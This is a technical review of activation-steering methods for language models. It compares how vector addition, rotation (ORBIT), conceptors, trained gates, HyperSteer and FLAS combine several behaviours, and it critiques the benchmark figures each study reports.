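Kang and colleagues tried four layers and five strengths for each attribute. Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers, and steering for the other two attributes worked best at the second. They then added the vectors together using those settings and tested each condition on 70 prompts. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for the search, so the chosen settings may suit the test prompts unusually well.

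With the safety-related attribute, adding vectors beat prompting on average in all four models, but the prompted models often refused to answer, which made them easier to beat. With conciseness, where refusals are not an issue, adding vectors generally scored below prompting. The evidence for reliable composition therefore comes mainly from one kind of pairing.

Adding all three attributes also beat prompting, but again the prompted models often refused. The three-way test is also less informative about length. It compared every model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, so a model that naturally writes shorter answers would get some credit for conciseness even without steering.

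The conciseness scoring is also generous because any reduction in length raises the score, while a separate judge rates relevance and coherence. Kang and colleagues present one answer about vaccines as a success, although it is in ungrammatical German ("Kein Infektion" instead of "Keine Infektion").

### How much does combination cost?

Gurgurov and colleagues score each pair by a harmonic mean, so a pair can score low because one attribute was already weak by itself. Their averages for single attributes allow a rough correction. If every language and behaviour kept its single score, the harmonic means over the 126 pairs would average about 73 for addition and 77 for prompting. The actual averages were 49.6 and 72.4, so combining attributes lowers the score by about 23 points for addition and 5 for prompting, and the scoring rule can't explain most of the gap between the two methods.

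The loss depends heavily on the target language. When the target was English, addition scored 70.6 and prompting 73.3, but for Arabic the scores were 26.5 and 69.2. The Arabic vector was already the weakest of the nine when used alone, but it still scored 64.1.

The results most likely disagree because the total size of the edit differed. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kang and colleagues added the language vector at strength 4 at layer 6 and the other vector at strength 6 at layer 14. At right angles, these add up to an edit of length about 7. Gurgurov and colleagues found that a strength of around 0.5 worked best for Llama models, but they applied it at all 32 layers. If the direction stayed the same from layer to layer and the layers did not counteract it, each attribute would contribute 16, and two at right angles would add up to an edit of length about 23. The median length of the residual stream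 in these models is between 11 and 12.

The true total must be smaller, because the directions change with depth. But this explanation still fits the damage to the models' general knowledge. Averaged over two Llama models and several multiple-choice tests, accuracy was 70.7 per cent without steering, 62.3 with one constant vector, and 41.6 with two. If the vectors only cancelled each other, we would not expect such a large loss on unrelated questions.

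Response length may also contribute. Kang and colleagues stopped the responses in their successful pairing after 64 tokens, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues allowed 256, and a constant push has more chances to derail a longer answer. Differences in how the studies identified the language are a less plausible cause, because Kang and colleagues used the stricter test, counting a response only if a classifier was more than 95 per cent confident.

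### Are right angles enough?

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles to each other. Their language and safety-related vectors are, while their language and conciseness vectors have a slight positive correlation. This correlation is a weak explanation for the poorer results with conciseness, because it appears in the late layers and they added the vectors at earlier ones. A small positive cosine should also make both effects slightly too strong, which is easy to correct.

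The later study suggests even more strongly that right angles between vectors aren't enough for addition to work, because its directions also had low cosine similarity and addition still failed. Gurgurov and colleagues divided the length of the combined edit by the sum of the separate lengths and got 0.736 on Llama 3.1 8B. Two equal vectors at right angles would give 0.71, and the concise and expert pair would give 0.52, so the edits cancelled very little. The researchers attribute the failure to how the edits interact in the residual stream, and they train gates together to adjust the strengths. Their comparison doesn't separate that interaction from oversteering, because they chose each constant strength for one attribute alone and kept it when adding the second. Lowering both constants for each pair would show how much of the loss comes from the size of the edit.

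## Which methods reduce interference between behaviours?

Adding fixed vectors together usually weakens each behaviour, and does so much more than prompting for the same behaviours together. Researchers have tried to reduce this interference by changing the geometry of the edits, steering with subspaces instead of single directions, and training the edits together. Joint training has the best results so far, but engineers have to repeat it for every new combination.

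### Removing what two vectors share

One way to reduce interference between two overlapping vectors is to make them perpendicular. The standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first vector and subtracts from the second its component along the first. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. Gram–Schmidt would leave the second of these vectors with 49 per cent of its length.

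Removing the part of one steering vector that lies along another stops it from pushing in that direction, but also removes everything the two concepts have in common, and each may need some of that. For example, warm and sycophantic replies both tend to validate the user's feelings. If that shared part is removed from the warmth vector, the vector may no longer make the text warm.

Ogasawara and colleagues don't use Gram–Schmidt. Their "parameterized steering" starts with what Stolfo and colleagues did for required words, moving the activation to a target value along the vector instead of adding a fixed amount:

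h' = h + (τ − u·h)u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length one, and τ is the target value, such as the average for the positive examples. Repeating the edit has no further effect, but when two vectors overlap, the second edit changes the value that the first one set.

Setting two behaviours one after the other can leave the first with the wrong sign. Suppose the warmth vector is (1, 0), the sycophancy vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation starts at (0, 0). The target projections are +1 for warmth and −1 for sycophancy. Setting warmth first moves the activation to (1, 0), and setting sycophancy then moves it to (−0.44, −1.08), where warmth is −0.44. In the opposite order, the activation ends at (1, −0.6), where sycophancy is +0.44.

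To solve this, Ogasawara and colleagues use the original vectors as coordinate axes, even though they aren't perpendicular. They write the relevant part of the activation as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and leave the rest unchanged. They set both coordinates to their targets at once, so the order no longer matters. In the example, coordinates of 1 and −1 give (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6).

The projections onto the two behaviours' vectors now have the right signs, but they are only 0.2 and −0.2. Projections of 1 and −1 would require coordinates of 5 and −5, and an edit five times as long. The coordinates are independent, but the vectors overlap as much as before, so subtracting one from the other still cancels most of what they share.

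On Llama 2 7B Chat, Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the multiple-choice score for one behaviour varied as they changed the strength of another. For strongly correlated pairs, the average standard deviation was 1.51 with addition and 0.83 with the grid. When they steered one behaviour down, the grid also roughly doubled the range over which they could steer the other, from 1.55 to 3.22. But setting the projections one after the other, without the grid, gave the same 3.22, so the improvement in this test came from setting a value instead of adding a fixed amount.

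The results for free text were different. A judge model rated the responses from 0 to 10, and setting the projections without the grid barely changed the ratings. Their average range was 0.09 when the other behaviour was steered down and 0.16 when it was steered up. With the grid, these ranges rose to 2.24 and 3.29, slightly above the 1.95 and 2.79 for addition.

The multiple-choice results on the newer Qwen 3 8B were mixed. The grid had a wider range than addition when the other behaviour was steered down (0.69 versus 0.54) but a narrower one when it was steered up (0.38 versus 0.62). This weakly supports the conclusion that the method mostly carries over to newer models.

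### Warmth without sycophancy

The motivating example in the same work is an AI therapist that should be warm but shouldn't agree with everything a patient says. Ogasawara and colleagues wrote a new dataset for warmth, in which only the delivery of the advice changes. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
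| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, on the grid | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The grid recovers some of the lost warmth, but the model is still much less warm than it was without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this to overlap that one direction per concept can't capture. When they plotted the training activations, they found almost none in the region for warm replies without sycophancy, so steering there means extrapolating beyond the examples.

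They also report a warmth score of 42.0 for adding vectors in the grid's coordinates, compared with 30.0 for ordinary addition. The formulas don't explain this gain, because adding 2 to the warmth coordinate and converting back is the same as adding twice the warmth vector. The difference must come from the step sizes or an implementation detail.

Removing shared directions can also lower scores. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness, less toxicity and less bias, setting the projections without the grid scored 84.0, 96.0 and 72.0 per cent respectively, compared with 78.5, 95.0 and 69.5 per cent with the grid. All three targets involve better-behaved answers, so their vectors may share a direction that helps with all of them, though Ogasawara and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

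### ORBIT rotates the activation

Adding vectors changes the length of an activation as well as its direction. ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, keeps the length and changes only the direction, at least in its basic form. It extends Angular Steering, a rotation method for single behaviours. For a set of target behaviours, it works as follows:

1. For each behaviour, take the difference-in-means vector and the main direction in which the individual differences vary around it.
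2. Find the smallest subspace that contains all of these directions. Three behaviours need at most six dimensions.
3. At each token, measure the activation's projection onto each behaviour's vector. If the projection is positive, the behaviour gets a weight of zero. If it is negative, its size becomes the weight.
4. Add up the behaviour vectors, multiplied by their weights, to get a target direction.
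5. Rotate the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points in that direction. Leave everything outside the subspace unchanged.

Suppose "concise" and "expert" are the two axes of a plane, and the activation's projection onto it is (−3, −4). Both behaviours need correcting, with weights 3 and 4, so the rotation moves the projection to (3, 4) and keeps its length at 5.

If the activation is (−3, 4), where the first component is "concise" and the second is "expert", only conciseness needs correcting. ORBIT rotates the activation to (5, 0), which reduces the expert component from 4 to zero even though it already had the right sign. The real cosine between these two behaviours is −0.45, so an activation of the same length pointing fully towards "concise" would have a projection of −2.25 on "expert". ORBIT edits the inputs to both halves of every layer, so later edits can restore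 some of the lost component.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on tones of voice and on five personality traits, including humour, empathy and deception. They compared it with addition and with K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier. Averaging their judge's scores from 0 to 10 equally over the three models gives:

| Targets | No steering | Addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
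|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 3.61 |
| Three traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 3.59 |
| Two tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 | 6.16 |
| Three tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 | 5.68 |

ORBIT has a large advantage over addition for traits but almost none for three tones, where addition scored slightly higher on two of the three models. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the share of targeted traits that improved. For pairs of traits on Llama 3.2 3B, the text gives 57 per cent for ORBIT and 32 per cent for addition, while the table gives 81 and 42 per cent.

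The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotating. Ghasemi and colleagues applied ORBIT throughout the model but addition only at a selected layer, and they suspect that this wider coverage is why ORBIT can move traits such as deception. Rotation alone did little when the activation had only a small component in the shared subspace, since there was little to rotate. ORBIT needs no training, but it worked best when they added a small push after the rotation and calibrated the strength of that push for each combination.

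### Conceptors let part of the activation through

A conceptor represents a concept as a set of directions, each of which it lets through to a different degree. To build one, an engineer records activations for the concept and computes their correlation matrix R. The conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a, the aperture, sets how much gets through. Along one of the main directions of R, where the activations have average squared size σ, the conceptor passes a fraction σ/(σ + a⁻²). With an aperture of 10, a⁻² is 0.01. A direction with σ = 0.09 passes at 0.9, and one with σ = 0.01 passes at 0.5. Widening the aperture raises both fractions towards 1.

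Conceptors can be combined without going back to the original activations. Their AND is

(C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If the two conceptors scale a direction by 0.9 and 0.5, their AND scales it by 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.5 − 1) = 0.47. If they scale it by 0.9 and 0.1, the AND scales it by 0.10. The AND therefore suppresses directions that are important for only one of the two concepts.

AND keeps what two concepts share and discards the rest, which is nearly the opposite of making vectors perpendicular. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between concepts' subspaces on a scale where 1 means identical. Political leaning and sentiment had an overlap of about 0.19, which they found too low for AND to be meaningful. Abortion and LGBTQ rights were a better match, at about 0.50.

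Someone who asks for formal and brief writing wants both qualities, including whatever belongs to only one of them. Despite its name, OR fits that request better than AND, because it passes a direction that either conceptor passes. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 in one direction, for example, combine to 0.90. But Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' experiments on combinations focus on AND and on keeping one concept while suppressing another, so they don't establish whether OR can steer towards two unrelated behaviours.

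A conceptor by itself also has trouble steering towards one pole of a concept rather than the other. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues train each conceptor on both poles together, such as positive and negative sentiment. On their Gemma models, the resulting subspace contains at least 95 per cent of the difference-in-means vector for sentiment, measured by squared length. They conclude that a conceptor can achieve anything adding the vector can.

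A conceptor used purely as a filter multiplies the activation along its main directions by a number between 0 and 1. This can shrink a negative component but can't make it positive, whereas adding a fixed vector can. Postmus and Abreu (2024) trained a separate conceptor for each target and, according to Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, successfully combined several of them with the AND operation.

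The clearest benefit of conceptors so far is less degenerate text. At layers where a concept occupied several dimensions, conceptors matched or beat addition and produced degenerate text 13 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for addition. However, these tests covered only single concepts, so they provide little evidence about interference between behaviours.

### Training vectors for a whole set of behaviours

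The methods so far combine edits that engineers built separately. MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trains one vector and one gate per behaviour, all at the same time:

h' = h + Σ Gᵢ(h)θᵢ

θᵢ is the vector for behaviour i, and its gate Gᵢ gives a strength between 0 and 1 for each token. In a question about how immigration has harmed the job market, "harmed" might need a push away from bias, while "the" needs nothing. After adding the vectors, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original length.

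The main part of the training loss compares the whole distribution of edited activations from bad responses with the distribution of activations from good ones, because matching only the averages can be misleading. If the good activations are −1 and +1, moving every bad activation to 0 matches the average but reproduces neither good activation. Comparing distributions also means the good and bad responses don't have to answer the same questions.

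Three penalties limit interference. One keeps the gates close to zero on activations that are already good, and another favours using few vectors on any bad activation. The third is the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors, which discourages overlap but still lets two related behaviours share a direction if that reduces the main loss enough.

Nguyen and colleagues report that MAT-Steer improved results on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, raising average accuracy by 3 per cent. When they used it to steer for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, its responses won 55.82 per cent of comparisons with those of the best earlier steering method. Both improvements are fairly small.

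Other teams have had trouble getting it to work. When Ghasemi and colleagues used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards pairs of personality traits, the average score rose only from 1.42 to 1.51, while ORBIT reached 3.08. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the second behaviour often had little visible effect, but they note that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general.

The penalties may explain these failures. Two of them are lowest when the gates are shut, so if their weights are too high, the best solution is to apply almost no steering. That would fit the test by Ghasemi and colleagues, where coherence was 97.8 with MAT-Steer and 97.7 without steering.

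K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a single classifier to recognise all the behaviours from an activation. At each token, it moves the activation in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the chosen behaviours fastest:

h' = h + α∇S(h)

K-Steering uses the gradient ∇S of a combined score S. Unlike a fixed vector, this gradient can change with the activation. But if S is just the sum of the separate scores, ∇S is the sum of their gradients, and the gradients of two behaviours still partly cancel when they point in opposite directions.

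Ghasemi and colleagues object that K-Steering has to run backwards through its classifier at every token. This takes more computation than adding vectors, but the classifier is small. For five behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, one pass through it takes about half a million multiplications, compared with roughly eight billion per token for the language model. A more serious drawback is that adding a behaviour means retraining the classifier, although one classifier for 20 behaviours should be able to serve any subset of them.

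K-Steering did poorly in tests by Ghasemi and colleagues and by Gurgurov and colleagues, but each group was presenting a rival method. Gurgurov and colleagues also describe K-Steering's classifier as nonlinear in their main text and linear in their appendix. If it was linear, each behaviour's score had the same gradient everywhere, so the method lost the flexibility that distinguishes it from adding fixed vectors.

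### Letting the gates learn together

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov and colleagues keep the difference-in-means directions fixed and train only the gates. They first train one gate per behaviour, each on its own. The German gate, for example, is trained only on activations that no other gate has changed. When a formality gate is also active, the German gate's input differs from its training data, so it may set the wrong steering strength.

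To fix this, they train with both gates switched on. They start from the two separately trained gates and adjust both to make the example responses more probable. In a sequential version, they freeze the first gate and adjust only the second.

The table gives the average over their nine models and 126 language-behaviour pairs, and the averages for two of the target languages.

| Method | All pairs | English | Arabic |
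|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Sequential gates | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Independent gates | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Constant-strength addition | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |

Joint gates scored at least 77.1 on every model, and at least 80 when Gurgurov and colleagues combined a language with two behaviours. ORBIT beat prompting when the target language was English but did very badly when it was Arabic. Perhaps the activations contain too little of an absent language for a rotation to bring out.

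If every language and behaviour had kept the score it got from its own gate, the 126 pairs would have averaged about 82. Independent gates score about 18 points below that, while joint gates score at least that high. The gain is more likely to come from coordination between the gates than from longer training, because Gurgurov and colleagues found that training single gates for longer brought no further improvement.

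On Llama 3.1 8B, the two gates tended to push harder at the same time after joint training. The average product of their strengths, ignoring their signs, rose from 0.080 to 0.459. The share of cases in which the strengths had the same sign fell from 71 to 39 per cent, so after joint training one gate often pushed towards its behaviour while the other pushed away from its own.

This complicates the idea that constant vectors fail when combined only because the total edit is too large. Constants of 0.5, a typical setting for the Llama models, have a product of 0.25, below the joint gates' 0.459. Independent gates pushed much less than either and still lost a lot. The timing and sign of each push evidently matter too, although pushes with changing signs may also partly cancel from layer to layer.

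Joint gates damage the model's knowledge less than adding constant vectors does. On the general-knowledge tests, adding two constant vectors cut average accuracy from 70.7 to 41.6 per cent, while joint gates for a pair of attributes cut it to 63.9 and a single gate to 68.1. Losing nearly seven points to control two attributes is still a considerable drop.

The lead over prompting may overstate the gates' advantage, because the prompt was one added sentence, such as a request to respond in German and formally, while the gates were trained on dozens of examples. The study's 14 behaviours also include complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text, and refusals on these again lower the prompting average.

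### A new bill for every combination

Per-behaviour modules must be trained for each behaviour, and joint gates must also be trained for each combination of behaviours. Covering every pair and triple from a library of 20 behaviours would take 1,330 rounds of joint training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the joint gates would contain about 500 million parameters, or 6 per cent of the model's size, compared with 2.6 million for the 20 single gates.

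Each round of training uses only 60 examples and 32 steps, although Gurgurov and colleagues also try several learning rates. The single gates have to be trained first, because starting joint training from random values lowered the average score by 11.1 points on one Llama model and 9.3 on another. The example responses should also show all the behaviours in the combination. A company that knows which few combinations it needs could easily do this, but a user who asks for an unexpected one would have to wait for the data and the training.

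Retraining would be less of a problem if gates trained to work with certain other gates also worked with new ones. Gurgurov and colleagues report that their gates also work for six languages not used to build them, including Chinese, Hindi and Czech. This doesn't show that the gates can handle an unseen combination of behaviours.

The independent gates give the best indication of performance on new combinations, because they were not trained on the combinations in which they were used. They averaged 64.8, well above constant-strength addition but below prompting. Every pair in the study includes a language, and each triple combines a language with one style and one safety-related behaviour, so no test combines two styles, such as formality and humour.

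A more informative experiment would train the formality gate alongside several partners, then combine it with a behaviour not used in its training. If the new combination scored close to 82, engineers could train one set of gates for the whole library. If the score fell back to about 65, they would still need to train a new set for each combination.

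## Can one model produce the edit from a written description?

HyperSteer (June 2025) and FLAS (May 2026) are text-conditioned models, so they need no further training for a new description. HyperSteer produces one vector for the whole response, while FLAS computes a new edit at every token.

### HyperSteer turns a description into a vector

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network that generates parameters for another network. In this case, it generates a steering vector. Sun and colleagues built it from a copy of the model they wanted to steer, keeping the first 22 of 26 layers for Gemma 2 2B and the first 34 of 42 for Gemma 2 9B. Training updates the copy's weights while the steered model stays frozen.

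Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, and the description is "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". The best version of HyperSteer works as follows:

1. The steered model reads the question, and HyperSteer takes its residual stream at layer 20.
2. The hypernetwork reads the description. At each of its layers, every token of the description also consults the steered model's activations through cross-attention, which compares the token with each activation and returns a weighted average that favours the closest matches.
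3. A small network turns the final state of the description's last token into one vector.
4. The steered model adds this vector at layer 20 at every token position and writes its answer.

The vector therefore depends on the question but stays the same throughout the answer.

Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 concept descriptions from AxBench, with 72 instructions for each. GPT-4o mini wrote responses that show the concept. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the model, with the vector added, assigns those responses a high probability. This training needs no negative examples.

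They also trained two simpler versions. One reads only the description, so it gives the same vector for every question. The other reads the question as text after the description, without access to the steered model's activations. The table gives their AxBench scores, out of 2.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
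| HyperSteer, question as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The description-only version predicts a fixed steering vector from words. On held-out concepts, also giving the hypernetwork the steered model's activations raised the score by 0.235 on the 2B model and 0.301 on the 9B model. Sun and colleagues gave the versions about the same number of parameters, so a larger hypernetwork doesn't explain the gain. Giving the hypernetwork the question as text helped less than half as much. The gain from activations fits Robertson and colleagues' finding that the best direction often changes with the question.

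### On par with prompting?

HyperSteer scores slightly higher than prompting on held-in concepts with both models, but on held-out concepts it falls 20 per cent short with the 2B model and 14 per cent short with the 9B model. Sun and colleagues describe it in their abstract as performing on par with prompting, though they acknowledge later in the paper that it is slightly behind. The held-out result matters more here, because the reason to have a text-conditioned model is to handle descriptions it has never seen.

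On held-out concepts, HyperSteer matched RePS, the best of the fixed vectors, on the 2B model and beat it on the 9B model, even though RePS had trained on the concepts it was tested on. LoReFT still did better than HyperSteer on the 2B model.

HyperSteer needed many training concepts to get there. Between 10 and 16,000 concepts, each tenfold increase raised its held-out score by roughly the same amount. If that trend continued, another modest improvement would require 160,000 concepts.

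Training HyperSteer on more concepts also reduces the computation needed for each concept. Sun and colleagues measured how much it needed to match the loss of separately trained ReFT-r1 vectors on ten test concepts. Each ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 trillion operations. HyperSteer's computation per concept fell as the number of training concepts grew, levelling off near 88 trillion operations. By their fitted formula, the two methods need the same computation at about 280 concepts. Training HyperSteer on all 16,000 concepts would take as much computation as training about 2,100 separate vectors.

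### FLAS moves each activation in steps

FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering) is the method of *Beyond Steering Vector*. It trains a velocity field v(h, t, c), a function that takes the current activation h, a time t and the description c, and returns the direction and speed at which h should move. Starting from the unsteered activation, FLAS repeats this update N times:

h ← h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

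The time t starts at 0 and increases by T/N after each step. With the standard settings of T = 2 and N = 3, the steps occur at times 0, 2/3 and 4/3, and each moves the activation by two thirds of the current velocity. The next layer of the language model receives the result of the last step.

A fixed steering vector is a special case. If the velocity depends only on the description, it is a constant vector δ(c), and each of the three steps adds (2/3)δ(c), for a total of 2δ(c). This is the rule h' = h + αv with a strength of 2, so T takes the place of α. The description-only version of HyperSteer has this form.

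When the velocity also depends on h and t, the path can bend. Suppose the velocity is (1, 0) until the first coordinate reaches 1, and (0, 1) from then on. With T = 2 and two steps, an activation at (0, 0) moves to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). With a single step, it goes straight to (2, 0).

FLAS computes the velocity with one transformer block, which resembles an extra layer of the language model. A frozen copy of the model's first two layers encodes the description. For each token of the text, the block adds a signal for the time, applies cross-attention to the encoded description, gathers information from earlier tokens through self-attention, and passes the result through a feedforward network. HyperSteer produces a single vector by having the description's tokens attend to the question. In FLAS, the text's tokens attend to the description instead, and each one gets its own edit, including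 newly generated tokens. In principle, the edit can weaken once the concept has appeared.

FLAS's block has 98 million trained parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, compared with 2.6 billion and 9.2 billion for HyperSteer. But FLAS runs the block three times for every new token, which slows text generation by 52 per cent on the 2B model and 39 per cent on the 9B model. HyperSteer takes more than three times as long as the unsteered model to process the question, then adds almost no time per token. Both delays are much shorter than the minutes it takes to train a module for a new behaviour.

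Like HyperSteer, FLAS is trained on AxBench's positive examples to make those responses more probable. One of its two additions is to draw the stopping time T at random between 0.5 and 2 for each training batch, which lets a user adjust the steering strength after training. If FLAS were always trained at T = 2, stopping at T = 1 would leave the activation at an intermediate point that training had never required to be useful.

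The other addition is a diversity penalty. For each example in a batch, FLAS averages the velocity at the last step over all tokens. It then computes the cosine similarity of these averages for every pair of different concepts and adds a tenth of the mean similarity to the loss. This discourages the block from learning the same push for every concept. Without the penalty, the held-out score on Gemma 2 2B fell from 1.015 to 0.932. At T = 4, twice the largest value used in training, the average fluency rating was about 0.2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it.

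### A clear lead on the small model and a tie on the larger one

On held-out concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting and 0.608 for HyperSteer. On Gemma 2 9B, FLAS scored 1.113, prompting 1.091 and HyperSteer 0.934. FLAS used T = 2 for every concept, without searching for the best strength for each one. Its scores on held-in concepts were only slightly higher, at 1.025 on the 2B model and 1.185 on the 9B model.

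On the 9B model, FLAS leads prompting by only 0.022, or 2 per cent. *Beyond Steering Vector* bases this score on 100 held-out concepts, too few to establish such a small difference. It also reports a test of the 2B model on all 500 held-out concepts, where FLAS averaged 1.003. Ninety-five per cent of random samples of 100 of these concepts had averages within 0.038 of that figure, so the choice of concepts alone could move a score by more than the 9B lead. The scores for prompting and HyperSteer also come from earlier papers that used a different list of held-out concepts. The held-out result on the 9B model is therefore a tie, although the paper calls FLAS the first learned method to "consistently outperform prompting". On the 2B model, the lead of 0.253 is far too large for sampling to explain.

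The developers also trained FLAS for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where it scored 0.960. They compare this with prompting on Gemma 2 2B. This comparison is not very informative, because Qwen3 seems to respond much better to prompts. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports that AxBench's prompting method had an average concept rating of 1.40 on a Qwen3 model of the same size and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

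The lead over prompting nearly disappears between 2B and 9B, perhaps because the larger model responds better to prompts. FLAS trains on about a million examples in which GPT-4o mini works odd concepts into ordinary answers, and this may teach a small model to do something it can't do from a written request. GPT-4o mini is also the judge. Sun and colleagues got better scores when they trained HyperSteer on GPT-4o mini's responses than on Gemma's own, and they suspect that the judge may give higher scores to text from the same model.

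MetaSteer offers some evidence that the training examples matter more than the form of the edit. Jafari and colleagues put the description in the prompt and train one small set of additions to the model's attention weights, using AxBench's concept data. Their method has no velocity field and doesn't edit the residual stream directly. Its average concept rating was 1.42 on both the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, compared with 0.74 and 1.03 for AxBench's prompting method. MetaSteer's overall scores of 1.51 and 1.52 aren't comparable with those of FLAS, because they match the harmonic mean of the average ratings, whereas AxBench calculates a harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results.

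One of the FLAS examples shows what a score slightly above 1 can mean. The user asks why stars are hard to see in a city, and the concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The prompted model explains light pollution without any figures, so its concept rating, and therefore its score, is 0. FLAS scores 1.2 for an answer saying that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and that rural areas might show 75 stars. These figures appear to be invented, but none of the three ratings measures accuracy.

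Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested FLAS and HyperSteer independently in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, retraining both on 500 concepts and testing them on some of those concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, FLAS again raised the concept rating more than HyperSteer (1.06 versus 0.79), but it also lowered the instruction rating more (0.67 versus 0.34). FLAS kept less than half of its overall gain when the questions were in other languages.

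### How many concepts does FLAS need?

The FLAS developers trained separate versions on 9, 500, about 1,900, about 5,500 and all 16,000 concepts. The held-out score on Gemma 2 2B rose with each increase. It passed prompting's score of 0.762 somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and showed no sign of levelling off at 16,000.

The improvement came mostly from the concept rating, while the instruction and fluency ratings stayed roughly the same, so a larger pool mainly helped FLAS find the right edit for a description. When FLAS was trained on only 500 or 1,900 concepts, raising T after training recovered a substantial part of the missing concept expression. Those versions had apparently learned useful directions for many unseen concepts but pushed the activations too weakly along them.

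Performance also became more even across concepts, with the standard deviation of their scores falling from 0.39 with 1,900 training concepts to 0.31 with 5,500 and 0.24 with 16,000. With the smaller training sets, FLAS did well on some unseen descriptions and badly on others. One explanation is that it does well when the training set includes a similar description, which is more likely with a larger set.

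### Where does the gain over HyperSteer come from?

*Beyond Steering Vector* includes ablations, in which the developers change one part of the method, retrain it and measure the effect. The table gives the held-out scores on Gemma 2 2B.

| Version of FLAS | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Four steps | 0.981 |
| Five steps | 1.011 |
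| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No self-attention | 0.969 |
| No feedforward network | 0.955 |
| Random starting weights | 0.968 |
| No cross-attention to the description | 0.109 |
| Edit at layer 10 instead of 20 | 1.044 |

FLAS can't follow a curved path with a single step, but it still beats HyperSteer by 0.229, which is 56 per cent of the standard version's lead of 0.407. One step is also enough to beat prompting on this model. Most of the remaining gain comes with the second step, and there is little or no improvement after the third.

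The most obvious difference between one-step FLAS and HyperSteer is that FLAS gives each token its own edit. This may explain much of the 0.229, but the ablations don't isolate its effect. The developers could test it by averaging the edits over all tokens and adding that average to every token. The diversity penalty is another difference, and removing it lowered the standard version's score by 0.083. The amount of training is a less likely cause, because FLAS trained on at most 2.6 million examples, counting repeats, while HyperSteer trained on about 3.5 million over three passes through its data.

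Self-attention contributes little. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.046, probably because the language model's own layers have already added information from earlier tokens to each activation. Even this drop may be due to variation between training runs. Four steps scored 0.034 below three, though five and ten did about as well as three, so retraining the network can probably shift the score by that much by chance. The paper's significance tests account for the choice of concepts but not for this variation.

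### Does effective steering need a curved path?

The FLAS paper concludes that effective steering requires edits that are curved, take several steps and vary between tokens, and that earlier ideas about the geometry of activations may be incomplete. It measures curvature by splitting the path into ten steps and comparing their velocities. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7), but early and late steps did not (below 0.25). In plots, the paths for all concepts started in a shared direction, then turned sharply towards separate regions.

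These measurements show that the trained network takes a curved path, but not that a good edit needs one. The language model receives only the activation at the end of the path. In the two-number example, the bent path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) ends at (1, 1), but a single step with velocity (0.5, 0.5) and T = 2 ends there too. In principle, a complicated enough one-step function could produce any set of end points that FLAS reaches in three steps. The bend is therefore evidence of how this network computes its edit, but may reveal little about the shape of the language model's activation space.

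Taking more steps also gives FLAS more computation, because each step runs the same block again on its own output. The developers tried two and three different blocks, but always with three steps, and neither version did better than one block. Three blocks with a single step would be a more useful comparison, because a score close to 1.015 would mean that the extra computation explains the gain and the path doesn't need to bend.

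The one-step version is also at a disadvantage because it computes its only velocity at time 0, when the time signal is the same whether T is 0.5 or 2. That one velocity therefore has to work reasonably well for every strength used in training. From the second step onwards, the time signal depends on T, so the standard version can adjust. Training a one-step version only at T = 2 would remove this disadvantage and show how much of the 0.178 gap between one step and three remains.

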